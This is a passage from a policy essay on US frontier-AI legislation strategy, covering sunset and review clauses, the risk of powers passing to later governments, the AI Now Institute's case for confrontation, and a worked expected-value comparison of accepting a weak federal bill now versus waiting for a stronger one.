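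This is sensible, though frontier safety attracted attention by itself in the summer of 2026. Having several drafts ready may also be easier than guessing which subject will be popular. The Carnegie Endowment concluded from earlier technologies that federal regulation is most likely when supporters and industry can compromise, and that Congress seldom overrides state law without a federal replacement. A draft that industry could tolerate is therefore worth having, even for a group that would rather pass a tougher one.

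Expiry dates and review clauses make a deal easier to sign, but they favour different people. When a rule expires, the previous law returns, so the side that liked the previous law can win by blocking a renewal. In the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues, no change was the most common result even after four years. Supporters of a rule with an expiry date therefore run a real risk of losing it through inaction. States benefit when limits on their power expire, and companies benefit when safety duties expire. A bill that contains both the limits and the duties could end them on the same day, so that each side has something to lose if talks fail.

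A review clause suits a rule's supporters better than a sunset clause because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. Supporters should still check who can change the rule after a review, and in which direction. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold after a review but never lower it.

### What if the next government uses the rule?

Officials who want lasting rules should also consider who will inherit them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that uses AI to make administrative decisions and adds standard criteria, logs and review steps to keep them lawful. These safeguards make open lawbreaking easier to catch, but they also make it predictable which decisions will raise an alarm, so later officials with bad intentions can revise a decision until it passes.

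Each government in the model chooses how much to automate and how far to standardise its checks, without knowing whether its successor will respect democratic limits. Once the checks deter open violations, adding more auditing and standardisation together can increase the danger. A later, well-meaning government may also be unable to reverse the system enough to make it safe. This result is theoretical and has no data behind it, and Peterson still thinks governments need standards and audits.

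His subject is the state's own use of AI, so the argument applies to rules for AI companies only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because powers outlast the reasons for granting them. The letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 probably relied on a 2018 export law, which Congress hadn't written with chatbots in mind. Advocates who want to give an official the power to block a model should first imagine the official they trust least using it. Short time limits, published reasons and a quick route to a judge would restrain that person without much hindering a responsible official.

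### The case for a fight

Some advocates think brokering is the wrong approach. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AI policy "a fight about power, not progress". In its roadmap, the institute advises advocates to show how the industry works against ordinary people, organise workers, adopt "zero-trust" policies, connect experts with campaigners, and offer a vision of innovation that doesn't centre on AI. It also suggests campaigning against data centres, software that sets prices and wages, and the use of AI in the Trump administration's cuts to government.

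In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) apply this to federal law, arguing that a weak law can do as much harm as no law because it makes the industry look regulated and may stop states from doing more. They cite Washington state, where advocates wanted to ban police use of facial recognition and the legislature instead passed a Microsoft-backed law that prescribed optional audits. A group that always expects a compromise could easily have called that law a success.

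Compromise can lock in a bad result, but the roadmap's best evidence comes from places where residents can block construction. Pressure from residents paused data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile, and American voters rejected data centres in almost every ballot measure on them in November 2026. Rules on frontier models are different because legislators have to write them, pass them and get them signed. A campaign can improve the terms of a compromise, but it can't remove the need for one while the president and Congress belong to different parties.

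### A weak bill now or a stronger one later?

In late 2025 Leicht argued that both the safety groups and the industry would lose by waiting, because neither would have much influence as voters came to care about jobs and children. He thought they should immediately trade broad limits on state law for narrow but serious federal safety rules. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* predicted instead that the industry would have to concede more in the next round.

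Transformer was right about the terms, because the safety groups got a better offer by waiting. The 2026 bills offered audits, then narrower limits on the states, and finally almost no limits. But Leicht has a point about timing, because a year later there was still no federal law and waiting had won the groups no protection.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worth it. Suppose a safety group can get a weak bill passed today by supporting it, but hopes for a strong one in two years. The group looks ten years ahead and gives each year under the strong law 10 points, each year under the weak law 4 and each year with neither law 0. These numbers are illustrative.

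If the group accepts, it expects 40 points from the weak law. It also sees a 10% chance that legislators will strengthen the law after two years, which would bring the total to 2 × 4 + 8 × 10 = 88. Accepting is therefore worth:

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 88 = 44.8

If it refuses, it gets nothing for two years. Then the strong bill passes with probability p and brings 80 points over the remaining eight years. There is also a 20% chance that the weak bill passes instead, which brings 32. Refusing is worth:

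80p + 0.2 × 32 = 80p + 6.4

Now suppose the weak bill also stops states from passing their own laws. The group lowers its estimate of the bill's value to 2.5 points a year and sees no chance of strengthening it. Accepting is then worth 25, and refusing is worth 80p + 4.

| Chance of a strong bill in two years | Refuse, if the weak bill leaves states free | Accept | Refuse, if the weak bill blocks states | Accept |
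|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62.4 | 44.8 | 60 | 25 |
| 50% | 46.4 | 44.8 | 44 | 25 |
| 40% | 38.4 | 44.8 | 36 | 25 |
| 30% | 30.4 | 44.8 | 28 | 25 |
| 20% | 22.4 | 44.8 | 20 | 25 |

If the weak bill leaves states free to pass their own laws, the group should wait only if it thinks the strong bill has more than a 48% chance of passing. If the weak bill blocks states, that threshold falls to about 26%. For a group that shares Brennan and colleagues' view and gives no value to a weak law that blocks states, waiting is better if the strong bill has any chance of passing. Much of the disagreement between AI Now and people who favour a deal is therefore about what a weak law is worth, and better forecasts wouldn't settle it.

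In the lobbying study, significant change came within two years on 17% of issues. A group with no better information should start by assuming about that chance of change, which is a reason to accept either bill. Where the White House was pushing for change, the figure was 58%, which favours waiting. An approaching election can also justify waiting, as it did for the Democrats who rejected the June 2026 draft, although they still have no law.

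The calculation assumes that the group's support decides whether the weak bill passes. Few groups have that much power, and the rest can press for amendments without giving up anything. It also assumes that refusing doesn't change the odds, but refusing might anger the sponsors or persuade them to offer more.

Companies that want fewer rules face the same choice, but the risk of waiting is the opposite. While they wait for a complete override of state law, states keep passing laws, so each year the companies have more laws to remove.

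No group can estimate its chances precisely enough to tell 45% from 50%. When the two choices are that close, it makes sense to prefer the one that is easier to undo. If a weak law leaves states free to pass their own, Congress or a state legislature can strengthen the rules in any later session, while undoing a federal ban on state laws takes another act of Congress.
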